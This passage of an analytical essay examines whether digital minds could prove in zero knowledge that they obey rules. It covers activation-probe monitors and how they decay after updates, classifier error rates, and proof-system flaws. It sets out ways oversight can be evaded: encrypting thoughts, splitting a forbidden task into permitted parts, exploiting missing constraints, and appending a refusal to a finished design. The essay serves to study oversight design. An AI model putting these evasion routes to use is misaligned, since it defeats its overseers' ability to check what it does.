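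Anthropic's researchers deal with this by looking for recurring themes and checking them with other methods. A predicate has to return yes or no, so a rule based on these explanations would need another program to judge them. The proof would also have to cover the whole language model that writes the explanations, which produces hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) for every state it reads.

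### A classifier for a mind that learns

A committed classifier stays fixed as the digital mind it checks changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested the effect of such changes by training probes on two language models, freezing the probes, and testing them again after various updates to the models. He measured the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop. Big drops occurred in at most about 3% of tests after the models' numbers were stored less precisely, and in 43% to 54% of tests after further training.

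Across all updates, probes for private information had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with 36% of tests for harmful-request probes and 8% for probes related to refusing unsafe requests. Even a little training can degrade a probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a fall of 8.1 points after one model trained on 256 examples. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes on a model still in training became almost useless within 1,500 training steps.

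But probes can keep working after a model changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful prompts, trained on four base models, still worked on later models built from them, even though the internal representations had rotated. So a classifier may still work after a mind changes how it represents something, though the change is a reason to test it again.

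Stale probes can also be repaired. In Duan's tests, new probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there in a different form. An easier repair, which needs no labels, is to run the same inputs through the old and new models and fit a mathematical map from the new states to the old ones. This fixed all 111 stale probes that Duan tried to repair.

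For a digital person, recordings could stand in for the old self, but the present self would have to go through the same images, stories or questions periodically. The map would become part of the rule. A person free to choose any map could pick one that turned every forbidden state into a harmless one, so they would also have to prove that they had fitted it by a fixed procedure. This assumes that a simple map can connect the ways the old and new selves represent the forbidden idea. The experiments covered routine updates to language models, and nobody has tested changes like those a person goes through over decades.

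### Asking an outside judge

Perhaps no formula can define weapon design, but an expert would recognise it. The predicate could then include a step that sends a passage of thought to the expert and uses the answer. Cryptographers call the expert an oracle, meaning an outside source, such as a person, a laboratory test or a database, that the computation can query but whose workings it cannot reproduce.

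In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether every computation that consults an oracle has a zero-knowledge proof. In one of their examples, an employer needs to know that a worker is fit to work at heights but should not see the medical records, which a doctor has to judge. They prove that no method works for every computation that consults an oracle, even if the prover and verifier can take much longer than the computation.

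The proof uses a table of random bits, which the oracle reveals one entry at a time. Each row has a label, and anyone who wants an entry must give the oracle the row's label and a column number. The prover claims that some row consists entirely of zeros, and the witness is that row's label. With labels of three bits, the table has eight rows and three columns:

```
label     real table     altered table
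 000        1 0 1            1 0 1
 001        0 1 1            0 1 1
 010        1 1 0            1 1 0
 011        0 0 1            0 0 1
 100        1 0 0            1 0 0
 101        0 1 0            0 0 0   <-- changed
 110        1 1 1            1 1 1
 111        0 1 1            0 1 1
```

Someone who knows the right label can check the claim with three questions, but anyone else has to search the table. With 100-bit labels, the table has 2^100 rows, which is far too many to search. Each row has a 1 in 2^100 chance of being all zeros, so about 37% of such tables have no all-zero row.

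Suppose the real table is the one on the left, so the claim is false. A cheating prover picks a label at random, here 101, and runs the honest prover's program, but gives it a zero whenever it reads row 101. The program then sends the same messages an honest prover would send if the table were the one on the right, where the claim is true.

A reliable verifier must reject those messages if the oracle holds the left-hand table and accept them if it holds the right-hand one. The messages are the same and the tables differ only in row 101, so the verifier can tell the cases apart only by querying the oracle about that row, which requires knowing the row's label. A reliable verifier that checks a true claim of this kind will therefore usually learn the witness, which it could not have found alone.

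This rules out even a weaker form of privacy, in which the verifier may learn something about the witness but not enough to recover a valid one. Adding an opponent to argue against the prover does not help. If the opponent knows the secret, it can pass the secret to the verifier. If it doesn't, the opponent and the verifier together act as a single verifier, and the same argument applies.

The overseer of a digital person would similarly need to see a passage of thought to check with the expert that it was innocent. But the theorem does not show that every rule involving human judgment has this problem. In a random table, the other rows give no information about row 101, whereas an expert's answers follow patterns. A private method could exist for a particular kind of judgment if it exploited those patterns. One attempt would be to train a classifier to predict the expert's answers.

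### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues also get around the result by having the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. When asked a question q, the oracle returns an answer a and a signature on the pair (q, a).

The person consults the expert and keeps the questions, answers and signatures. They then prove in zero knowledge that they hold validly signed answers with which the predicate returns yes. Checking a signature is ordinary arithmetic, so the proof no longer involves the oracle. The overseer needs only the expert's public key and learns neither the questions nor the answers. The method works for any computation that consults an oracle, and the proofs are quick to check. It assumes only that the signer can be trusted and that the hash functions are secure.

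With this method, the expert who signs the answers sees the questions, which for a content rule are the person's thoughts. The person must trust the expert to keep them private, and the overseer must trust the expert to sign only honest answers and to guard the signing key. The expert also needs enough context to tell what a passage means, so the passages may have to be long.

A classifier could reduce the number of passages the expert sees. The predicate would require that every passage either scores below a limit or comes with the expert's signature on both the passage and the word "permitted". Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model in a similar way, using the language model only when the probe's result was uncertain. Referring 8% of prompts to the language model gave fewer errors than using either alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. At that rate, the expert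 would still see a great deal of a digital mind's private thought.

The signer could also be a program running on tamper-resistant hardware, so that no human would read the referred passages. This would be a more limited version of Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector, because it would receive only those passages and not the whole record. If an ordinary program could make the judgment, however, the person could include that program in the proof and do without a signer, though the proof would be much larger.

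The theory assumes that an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, but a tired or uncertain human expert might not, and a person could resubmit a passage until the expert answered "permitted". Chiesa and colleagues have the signer reuse its first signature when a question is repeated. Changing a few words to get a new answer would not help, since the signature would then be on a passage that does not appear in the committed trace.

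## What legitimate thinking would formal rules forbid?

A rule is overbroad when it forbids legitimate thinking along with the thinking it was meant to stop. For example, a vaccine researcher and a weapon designer could both work out how a virus evades the immune system. If a rule forbids any thinking flagged by a classifier trained to recognise weapon design, and the classifier flags the researcher's thinking, the researcher has broken the rule, even though its authors never meant to stop vaccine research.

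Rules that ban listed programs or cap resources can also be too broad. A ban on software for designing toxic molecules also stops a chemist who wants to check that a new medicine isn't poisonous. A cap on training other minds also stops a large training project that would harm nobody. But the chemist can read the list in advance and look for another method, whereas a person can't be sure whether a classifier will flag a thought without having the thought.

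Under U.S. free speech law, a court can strike down a law as overbroad if it "prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech" relative to its "plainly legitimate sweep". The Supreme Court restated this test in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). The law's improper uses must be realistic and far out of proportion to its proper ones. Even someone the law could properly punish can challenge it, because an overbroad law may lead people to stay silent rather than risk punishment, and society would lose what they would have said.

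Helaman Hansen sold hundreds of noncitizens a false route to citizenship, and prosecutors charged him under a law against "encouraging or inducing" illegal immigration. An appeals court read those words in their everyday sense, which would cover telling an undocumented immigrant about social services, and struck the law down. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, reading the words in their criminal-law sense, which covers only people who intend to bring about a particular unlawful act. The dissenting justices feared that the wording could still deter legitimate speech, according to an encyclopedia article on the case, *United States v. Hansen* (Vile, 2023).

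A content rule could easily flag far more innocent thought than harmful thought. Suppose one person in a million is designing a weapon, everyone has 1,000 episodes of thought a day, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent episodes. A million people would then produce about a million false flags a day. Even if the classifier flagged all 1,000 of the designer's episodes, 99.9% of flags would fall on innocent thought.

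In *Hansen*, the judges upheld the law by reading a requirement of intent into it. But a computer applies a predicate exactly as written. If an overseer wanted the content rule to cover only people who intend to build a weapon, they would have to write a test for that intent, and the trace would have to contain evidence of it.

### Six hard cases

A vaccine researcher differs from a weapon designer in purpose. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives another example: the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

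A trace might show the researcher's purpose, but the purpose that matters may belong to someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the overall goal, so even a perfect reading of their minds would have found good intentions.

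An arms inspector may have to reconstruct an entire weapon from photographs and purchase orders and judge whether it would work, so the inspector's reasoning can be as complete as the designer's. Anthropic banned an analyst in China who had used public sources to identify the parts and suppliers of a microwave weapon in order to copy it and develop countermeasures. An inspector could take many of the same steps, but with a mandate and no intention of building anything. A trace can show the mandate, as a document signed by the inspectorate. It can also show that the inspector has made no plans to build the weapon so far, but not that they never will.

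A historian's reasoning about a weapon is usually less complete than a weapon developer's. Explaining who knew what in a wartime nerve gas programme doesn't require solving the technical problems again, and a trace could show that the historian never solved them. But a historian who asks why a programme failed may need to work out what would have made it succeed.

A weapon in a novel only has to convince readers, so its design can have gaps that a trace of the computation would reveal. Intent is harder to judge, because a novelist may imagine wanting to kill thousands of people in order to write a convincing poisoner. A classifier for murderous intent would have to distinguish the character's intent from the novelist's.

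Intrusive thoughts differ from the thinking a rule targets because the person doesn't want them. *Maternal unwanted and intrusive thoughts of infant-related harm, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression* says that between 70% and 100% of new mothers report unwanted thoughts of harm coming to their baby, and as many as half report thoughts of harming the baby on purpose. *Involuntary Cognitions in Everyday Life* describes an early study by Rachman and de Silva in which 99 of 124 people outside treatment reported obsessional thoughts. Experienced clinicians who read a mix of thoughts from patients and non-patients had trouble identifying the patients'. The patients' thoughts were longer, more frequent and harder to dismiss, and a trace could show all three differences.

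It is less clear that such features would identify dangerous people. *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts* (Fernandez, Daffern and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers study unwanted aggressive thoughts mainly in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and "aggressive scripts" mainly in people with a history of violence. The paper considers it premature to assume that the two have very different implications for the risk of violence. For the content rule, a thought's completeness is a better guide, because a working design, unlike a horrible image, almost certainly can't come to mind unintentionally. Policing one's own thoughts so that a proof shows no violations might also backfire, since *Classification of intrusive thought patterns* lists excessive control of intrusive thoughts among the factors involved in their occurrence.

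Finally, a person may think about a forbidden act to work out why it would be wrong. Someone deciding whether to refuse a job at a weapons laboratory has to consider what the weapon would do and how their work would contribute to it. Unlike the designer, they don't intend to act, and they may end up rejecting the idea. A proof about a finished trace can take that rejection into account. But if the rule excused any train of thought that ended in a refusal, a designer could finish designing the weapon and then add a refusal to satisfy the rule.

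### The case for a blunt rule

Legal philosophers have used the example of a ban on vehicles in a park to argue about rules and their purposes since 1958. H.L.A. Hart held that the rule has a core of cases it clearly covers, such as ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. Lon Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for.

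In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) sees a deeper disagreement between Hart and Fuller about how formal law should be. According to a review in Jotwell, he agrees with Hart that rules often have a plain meaning that people can apply without considering purposes, and credits Fuller with recognising that American judges depart from that meaning in rare cases.

Like Fuller's truck, the vaccine researcher is covered by the rule's wording but not by its purpose. Human enforcers often make allowances in such cases, but a predicate always applies the wording. In Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida's *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), moral purposes influenced people who judged spontaneously, while people in conditions that favoured analysis kept closer to the text.

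There are good reasons to want rules with fixed wording and no exceptions for good purposes. Such exceptions reward people who can fake a good purpose, and the most dangerous people may be the best at it. Anthropic observes that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. Fixed wording also restrains the overseer, who could otherwise decide that the purpose of a weapons rule covers angry thoughts about the government.

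Rules may also forbid legitimate thinking because missing a dangerous case can do far more harm than blocking a harmless one. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, including some that were very likely harmless, because misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August 2026 cut the number of blocked queries by about 85% in the company's tests, but the safeguards still excluded professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

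A block of this kind harms the user fairly little, because a less capable model answers instead. But when a rule forbids a digital person from following a line of thought, there is no second mind to follow it for them.

### A clean day and a clean year

Even a fairly accurate classifier would make it hard to prove innocence. Suppose again that a mind has 1,000 episodes a day and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. If the errors are independent, an innocent person has a probability of 0.999^1000, or about 37%, of getting through the day without a flag. For a clean year to be 99% likely, the error rate p has to satisfy

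(1 − p)^365,000 = 0.99,

which gives about 1 in 36 million.

| Innocent episodes wrongly flagged | Chance of a clean day | Chance of a clean year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Less than 1 in 10^158 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 69% |
| 1 in 36 million | 99.997% | 99% |

Current classifiers fall far short of the last row. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect help with cyberattacks from a language model's internal states. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions at one setting and 0.09% at a stricter one. If a mind's episodes were like those sessions, an innocent person would have no false flags on 0.4% of days at the looser setting and 41% at the stricter one. On a harder set of conversations, the stricter setting reduced false flags from 5.44% to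 0.98%, but it also reduced detection of harmful conversations from 94.1% to 80.2%.

It would also be hard to show that a classifier was good enough. One of the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested for comparison flagged none of the 3,217 sessions. That record is still compatible with an error rate of 0.12%, at which an innocent mind would fail on 70% of days. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 36 million, testers would need about 108 million innocent episodes without a flag, or about 300 years of one mind's thought.

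These calculations treat episodes as independent, but real errors cluster. False alarms in computer security usually come from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as emergency repairs, according to *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026). *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports three false alarms from a classifier for dangerous proteins, all triggered by proteins used in medicine or basic research.

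Alfano and colleagues' classifier flagged 0.80% of the passages in harmless conversations, but 21.0% of the harmless passages in conversations that also contained harmful ones. Labeling errors may explain part of that gap, since many of the flagged passages looked harmful when the researchers read them.

Errors can be rare for most people and still happen almost every day to a small group. Suppose 99% of people rarely think about anything close to weapons and have an error rate of 1 in 100,000, while the other 1%, including virologists and inspectors, have a rate of 1 in 10. The average is still about 0.1%. Most people would get through 99% of days without an error, but people in the 1% would almost never get through a day without one.

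### Remedies and their costs

The overseer could allow a limited number of flags. The predicate would count them as the resource rule counts computation, and the proof would show only that the total was within the limit. With independent errors at a rate of 0.1%, an innocent mind averages one flag a day and has a more than 99% chance of staying within a limit of seven a day for a whole year. But a guilty mind could use the same allowance to spread a long project over many days. The limit also wouldn't help the virologist, who averages 100 flags a day. Raising it enough to help would allow everyone else about 100 episodes of weapon design a day.

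Another option is to exempt people by licence. AI companies already do this for biologists. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations to verify their identity and have a research purpose that fits their mission. They must have controls against misuse by insiders and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion. Anthropic concluded from its own investigations that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably identify intent.

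A digital person could prove in zero knowledge that every flagged episode fell within a valid licence, without revealing which licence it was. This would help the vaccine researcher and the inspector, who have institutions to vouch for them, but not the novelist or someone with intrusive thoughts. A licence also covers a subject regardless of what the holder does with it, so the scientists at Biopreparat could all have held one. If the licensor withdrew a licence, the holder would lose the right to think about their own profession.

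An appeal would let the person show a flagged episode to a reviewer. If they had committed to each episode separately, they could open that one alone, and the reviewer could confirm that it came from the real trace. At an error rate of 0.1%, an innocent person would disclose about 365 episodes a year. A million such people would file a million appeals a day, which would require about 21,000 full-time reviewers at ten minutes per appeal.

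The disclosed episodes would be unusually sensitive, and many would involve intrusive thoughts. A single episode may also not be enough to settle the matter. In their biology cases, Anthropic's investigators could study long series of exchanges and still did not assert that the scientists involved had intended harm.

The overseer could also narrow the rule to finished designs, for example by counting a plan as a breach only if it includes both a way to produce the agent and a way to spread it. This would spare most historians and novelists, people with intrusive thoughts, and people reasoning about right and wrong. Vaccine researchers and inspectors would still need licences, but there are few of them. However, a designer could legally complete every step but the last.

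A rule about outputs would go further and check only what leaves the mind, such as messages, files and orders to a laboratory. This would require far fewer tests. At an error rate of 0.1%, a person who produced ten documents a day would have a 99% chance of a day with no test errors, but a 99% chance of a year with none would require a rate of about 1 in 360,000. The rule would let the person keep a finished design in memory indefinitely, and it would not cover mind crime, which happens entirely in private thought.

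## What can a formal rule fail to catch?

A digital person could break a rule and still give a valid proof of having kept it. An overseer must translate the rule into a predicate, the predicate into equations and the equations into software, and each translation can go wrong. Under the listed-program rule, for example, the predicate might not recognise a rewritten copy of program 3. The equations might check a program number without tying it to the program that ran. The software might accept a proof that doesn't satisfy the equations. These errors can occur even when a proof covers the whole trace, so they are a separate problem from computation on other machines and from breaches too rare for random checks to find.

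### Gaps between the rule and the predicate

A specification gap occurs when the written predicate fails to catch forbidden processing. Careful drafting can narrow these gaps, but it can't remove them without also forbidding innocent processing, as several results in computer science show.

Adding steps that do nothing gives any program endlessly many equivalents, so a finite list always misses some. Testing what a program computes doesn't solve this, because by Rice's theorem any such test that always gives an answer must either miss some equivalents of program 3 or reject some programs that do something else.

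Encryption creates a different kind of gap by hiding what the numbers in a trace mean. Since 2009, cryptographers have known how to run any computation on data that stays encrypted throughout. Encryption is secure only if nobody without the key can feasibly tell the encryptions of two messages apart. The same limit applies to a predicate, because it has to be quick to evaluate. If the key is not in the trace, no predicate can distinguish an encrypted weapon design from an encrypted novel of the same length.

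A forbidden task can also consist entirely of permitted parts. Suppose two minds each hold one random bit, and the combination is forbidden if the bits differ. Each bit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not they differ, so no test on one mind's trace can do better than chance. Cryptographers use the same fact to divide a secret key among several people so that no single person learns anything about it. When one person spreads a task over months, the parts are all in the same trace, but a predicate that checks each episode separately will still fail to detect the combined task.

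A classifier's training examples never settle every case. The toy probe described earlier had weights of 3 and −2 and a limit of 10. If the second number in the state was zero in every training example, weights of 3 and 5 would have fitted those examples equally well. But for the new state (2, 3), the first probe gives a score of 0 and passes the thought, while the second gives 21 and flags it. Nothing in the training data shows which is right. The usual guarantees of a classifier's accuracy assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, and someone with an original idea for a weapon would break that assumption.

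### Equations that accept too much

Even if a predicate is perfect, a proof can succeed for someone who broke the rule if the equations leave part of the predicate out. Suppose the equations for the toy resource rule omit the condition b² − b = 0, which makes each of the four secret numbers a binary digit. A person who has used 17 units, when the limit is 15, then needs four numbers that combine to 15 − 17, which is 99 modulo 101. They can set the last "digit" to 99 and the others to 0, and the proof succeeds. Honest people wouldn't notice the mistake, because their digits are already zeros and ones.

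Cryptographers call such a set of equations under-constrained, and this is the most common serious flaw in real proof systems. Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities reported between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 99 were in circuits, the sets of equations that represent particular computations, and 95 of the 99 came from missing constraints. Mistakes in translating a program's logic into equations caused 32 of the 95, and failing to restrict the inputs caused another 25.

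Many newer systems are zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs. Their developers write equations for a whole processor once, and the system can then prove the execution of any program that runs on that processor. A digital person might well use something similar, which would leave fewer equations to write. However, a single missing equation could affect every proof made with the system.

Researchers keep finding such flaws. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them, including one in a system that had already passed audits. Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026), in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*, found another eleven in five systems. In their example, a machine should add 3 and 1, but its equations accept 7 as well as 4.

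*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 known zkVM bugs, 28 of which were missing constraints. In one, a system called OpenVM split a number into two parts without checking the size of the larger part, so it would accept 8,191 in place of 4,095. Ordinary testing can't reveal such a bug, because the program still gives the right output when an honest prover runs it. Testers have to alter the secret witness and check whether it still satisfies the equations. This approach detected 25 of the known bugs, compared with 5 for the best earlier tool, and found 14 new ones, which the developers have fixed.

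The other nine known bugs were errors in running legitimate programs, such as crashes, that would leave an honest prover without a valid proof. Because of such a bug, a digital person who had obeyed the rules could appear to have broken them.

Automated tools find fewer flaws in complete systems than in isolated pieces of code. In *SoK*, Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) ran six tools on real vulnerabilities in circuits. Together, the tools caught 32 of 70 when the researchers isolated the faulty code, but only 11 of 56 when the tools had to search the whole project. No tool caught any of the six flaws that came from a circuit's basic design.

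A missing constraint went unnoticed for about four years in Zcash, a digital currency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep payments private. On May 29, 2026, the security researcher Taylor Hornby, working with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, found a flaw in Orchard, Zcash's main private pool of money. According to Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, the flaw had been there since Orchard launched in May 2022 and would have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit coins. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Orchard package* traces it to a missing copy constraint, an equation that should force a value in one place to equal the value in another. In a compliance proof, a mistake like this could let a person prove that program 10 is permitted while running program 3.

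Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw, partly because expert cryptographers had missed it for years. But they can't confirm this from the cryptography alone, because Orchard's privacy would hide counterfeit coins as well as genuine ones. An overseer who discovered a flaw in a compliance system would similarly be unable to tell from the proofs already accepted whether anyone had exploited it.

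A flaw in a proof system is easier to repair when the system protects money than when it protects a record of obedience. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) describes how Zcash opened a replacement pool in July 2026 and capped the total that could leave the old one. Nobody can cap the damage from a forbidden thought this way. The overseer could instead ask everyone to prove their old traces again with corrected equations, since the original commitments would still fix what those traces contained. This would work only for people who had kept their traces, and it could take a very large amount of work.

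### Software that does not match the equations

The equations can be correct while the software that uses them is wrong. In September 2026, a forged withdrawal cost the payment system Payy about $1.9 million. According to *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026), Payy's own circuit was correct, but the proof software underneath it had a bug. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 13 bugs in four sets of tools that turn written circuits into equations and proofs. Seven of the bugs could have let a false statement through.

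Some failures are much simpler. In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a system of this kind. The security firm zkSecurity has since described what it calls the first. Its *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* traces the attack to a skipped step in setting up the verifier, which let anyone who noticed forge proofs without a witness. A few days later, the same mistake turned up in a much larger lottery application.

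Compilers are another weak point. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that a zkVM runs. The proof covers only the machine code, so it can be valid even if a compiler bug makes that code do something the programmer didn't intend. Tan and colleagues tested 88 known compiler bugs, and 48 of them produced wrong outputs on SP1, a popular zkVM.

Existing programs rarely trigger these compiler bugs by accident. Tan and colleagues compared 552 pairs of programs built with faulty and corrected compilers. In 447 pairs the machine code was identical, and the rest had equivalent code or gave the same results on every input tested. But someone who could contribute code to the compliance software might trigger a bug on purpose, and reviewing the source code would not expose it. The overseer would need to control the compiler and keep track of its known bugs.

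### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians and programmers can rule out many of these errors with Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so any theorem it accepts follows from the definitions and stated assumptions. Unlike a test, a theorem can cover every possible input. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) reports Lean proofs that two of OpenVM's hash function circuits include every necessary constraint.

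Lean proofs can also apply directly to running software. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of the messaging protocol Signal from its unmodified machine code, so nobody has to trust a compiler. Lean's kernel has checked the proof, so nobody has to read its roughly 6.5 million lines, but it depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to get right.

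A proof about a model of the software is weaker than a proof about the software itself. *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*, which was online by early May 2026, includes a theorem that one of Orchard's multiplication methods, which works bit by bit, gives the same answer as standard multiplication. Later that month, Hornby found the counterfeiting flaw in Orchard's code for that operation. The theorem was correct, but it covered only the method of multiplying. The flaw was that the real equations did not force a prover to use the right input.

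After the repair, zkSecurity used Lean to prove that Orchard's main circuit accepts all valid payments and no invalid ones. Its *Audit of Zcash* (2026) warns that nothing mechanically connects the Lean version to the running code, so the firm might have verified a slightly different circuit. In one place, the AI-assisted translation required every message to have at least one part. This hid a real flaw that affects empty messages, which Orchard never uses.

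The definitions need particular care. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Anthropic's Claude to check 30 pages of new cryptography in Lean. The work exposed an error in the original paper, which had claimed a stronger form of zero knowledge for one protocol than the protocol had. But Claude's definitions contained mistakes that Lean's kernel could not catch. Some swapped "for every" and "there exists", which is like confusing "every lock has a key" with "one key opens every lock". Others assumed a cheating prover with less information than a real one would have.

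According to Kolozyan and colleagues, no zkVM has a machine-checked proof that covers the whole system. FlashProve, an Anthropic prototype for proving which language model wrote a reply, has Lean proofs of its protocol and a verifier written in Lean. But Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all agree. The program that makes the proofs has no formal verification. It can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but a bug in it could leave an innocent person without a proof or leak their secrets.

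Lean proofs also assume that the underlying cryptography is secure, which can turn out to be false. In December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack the cryptography in some privacy applications (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*).

For compliance proofs, Lean could in principle show that a set of equations accepts a trace only when the danger score stays below 10, but not that a score below 10 means the person isn't designing a weapon. The second proof would require a formal definition of weapon design to compare with the score, and an overseer who had one would use it as the predicate instead of the score.

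### Permitting only approved processing

The main reply to specification gaps is to reverse the rule. Instead of listing what is forbidden, the overseer lists what is allowed and treats everything else as a breach. In the toy version of the listed-program rule, suppose programs 7 and 10 are the only approved ones. The person then proves that every step satisfies

(v − 7)(v − 10) = 0 (modulo 101).

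Program 10 passes because its second factor is zero. Program 3 gives (−4)(−7) = 28 and fails. Every rewritten version of program 3 also fails, including versions nobody has thought of yet, so the overseer no longer has to predict how someone might evade the rule.

A stricter rule can also forbid legitimate programs, a problem called overbreadth. Suppose there are 1,000 programs, of which 10 are harmful, and the overseer knows about 6 of the harmful ones. Banning those 6 lets 4 harmful programs through and blocks no legitimate ones. If the overseer instead allows only 200 carefully reviewed programs, and the reviewers miss one harmful program among them, the specification gap shrinks from 4 programs to 1, but the rule now forbids 791 of the 990 legitimate programs. In general, removing traces from the set a rule accepts can never widen the specification gap or reduce overbreadth.

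An allowed list also works only if the approved items are limited in what they can do. Some programs carry out whatever instructions they find in their data, so approving one of them approves every program. The mind's own program is just as flexible, since a person can follow another program's steps in their head, as people do with pencil and paper. Someone can also combine approved steps into a forbidden whole, unless the overseer also approves the combinations. If an equation is missing, the person may be able to enter an approved program's number no matter which program they ran.

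An allowed list helps the listed-program rule most, because programs are separate items that someone can review before use, and the check is simple. People would have to wait for approval before running anything new, a serious burden for a programmer but a small one for most others. The rule still would not catch an approved program, or the mind itself, imitating an unapproved program.

For the resource rule, the overseer could count all computation as training unless it belonged to an approved kind, such as running a known weather model. Someone could then no longer avoid the limit by training another mind in an unfamiliar way, and spreading the work over many days wouldn't help, because the running total would include all of it. But they might still disguise training as one of the approved kinds. And a scientist running a large, unusual simulation would use up the allowance without training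 anything.

The content rule works worst. Nobody could list every permitted thought, so the overseer would need a classifier that accepted only thinking similar to approved examples. It would tend to reject original ideas, which are by definition unlike earlier ones. If 1% of an innocent mind's 1,000 daily episodes were too unfamiliar to pass, that mind would break the rule ten times a day. The classifier could still miss a weapon design that resembled ordinary chemistry.

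An overseer could compromise by applying allowed lists only to separate programs and outside tools, such as chemistry simulators, and a narrower ban to the rest of the mind. A digital mind could then think freely about unfamiliar subjects, but the narrower ban, with its gaps, would be the only restriction on a mind that could design a weapon without those tools.

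## How can a mind that runs without stopping prove its whole history?

The compliance claim covers a trace of fixed length, but a digital person's computation continues indefinitely. The person could store the whole trace and prove it later, but the overseer might then learn of a breach decades late, and the storage would be enormous. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves which text a language model produced. When a model with 32 billion parameters processes 16,384 tokens, the trace contains about 600 billion values, too many to fit in the memory of the machine that makes the proof. At four bytes each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes. A mind that produced one such trace every minute would need about 1.3 billion gigabytes of storage a year.

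Proving each day separately would let the person delete a day's trace once its proof was finished. But the overseer would have to check that each day began in exactly the state where the previous one ended, and after a century there would be about 36,500 proofs to check. It would be better to replace yesterday's proof each day with one that also covers today and is no longer.

### Proofs about earlier proofs

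Valiant (2008), in *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency*, worked out how a computation can prove its whole history while it is still running. He imagined a computation that takes humanity many generations. Each generation hands the next the contents of the machine's memory and a proof that they are correct, since its successors might otherwise abandon the project. A record of every past memory state would be enough proof, but the longer the computation ran, the more space the record would fill and the longer it would take to check. Short proofs of long computations already existed, but making one took enough memory to hold the whole record.

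Incrementally verifiable computation, or IVC, takes advantage of the fact that checking a proof is itself a computation. A prover can write the check as equations and prove that it succeeded. For a digital person, the method would work as follows, with the overseer seeing only commitments to the states:

1. The person starts in state s₀, thinks for one step and reaches s₁. They prove that s₁ follows from s₀ under the mind's program and that the step obeyed the rule.
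2. They think for another step and reach s₂. The new proof shows that s₂ follows from s₁, that this step also obeyed the rule, and that the person has checked a valid proof of step 1.
3. They delete the old proof and continue. The proof at step n shows that step n was valid and that the person checked a valid proof of all earlier steps.

The overseer checks only the latest proof. If it is valid, the person must have had a valid proof for the first n − 1 steps, and therefore one for the first n − 2, and so on back to s₀.

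Valiant requires each prover to show that it has seen a valid earlier proof because, as with the trace itself, showing that one exists is not enough. He compares this to trusting a claim because a reasonable person is convinced of it, which is sensible, rather than because a reasonable person could be convinced of it.

Valiant's construction merges proofs in a tree. The prover combines the proofs for two equally long, neighbouring stretches of the computation into one proof of the same size, which shows that the prover had both. After 13 steps, the prover holds three proofs, covering the first 8 steps, the next 4 and the last 1. After a billion steps, it holds at most 30. The verifier checks each proof and confirms that every stretch begins where the previous one ended.

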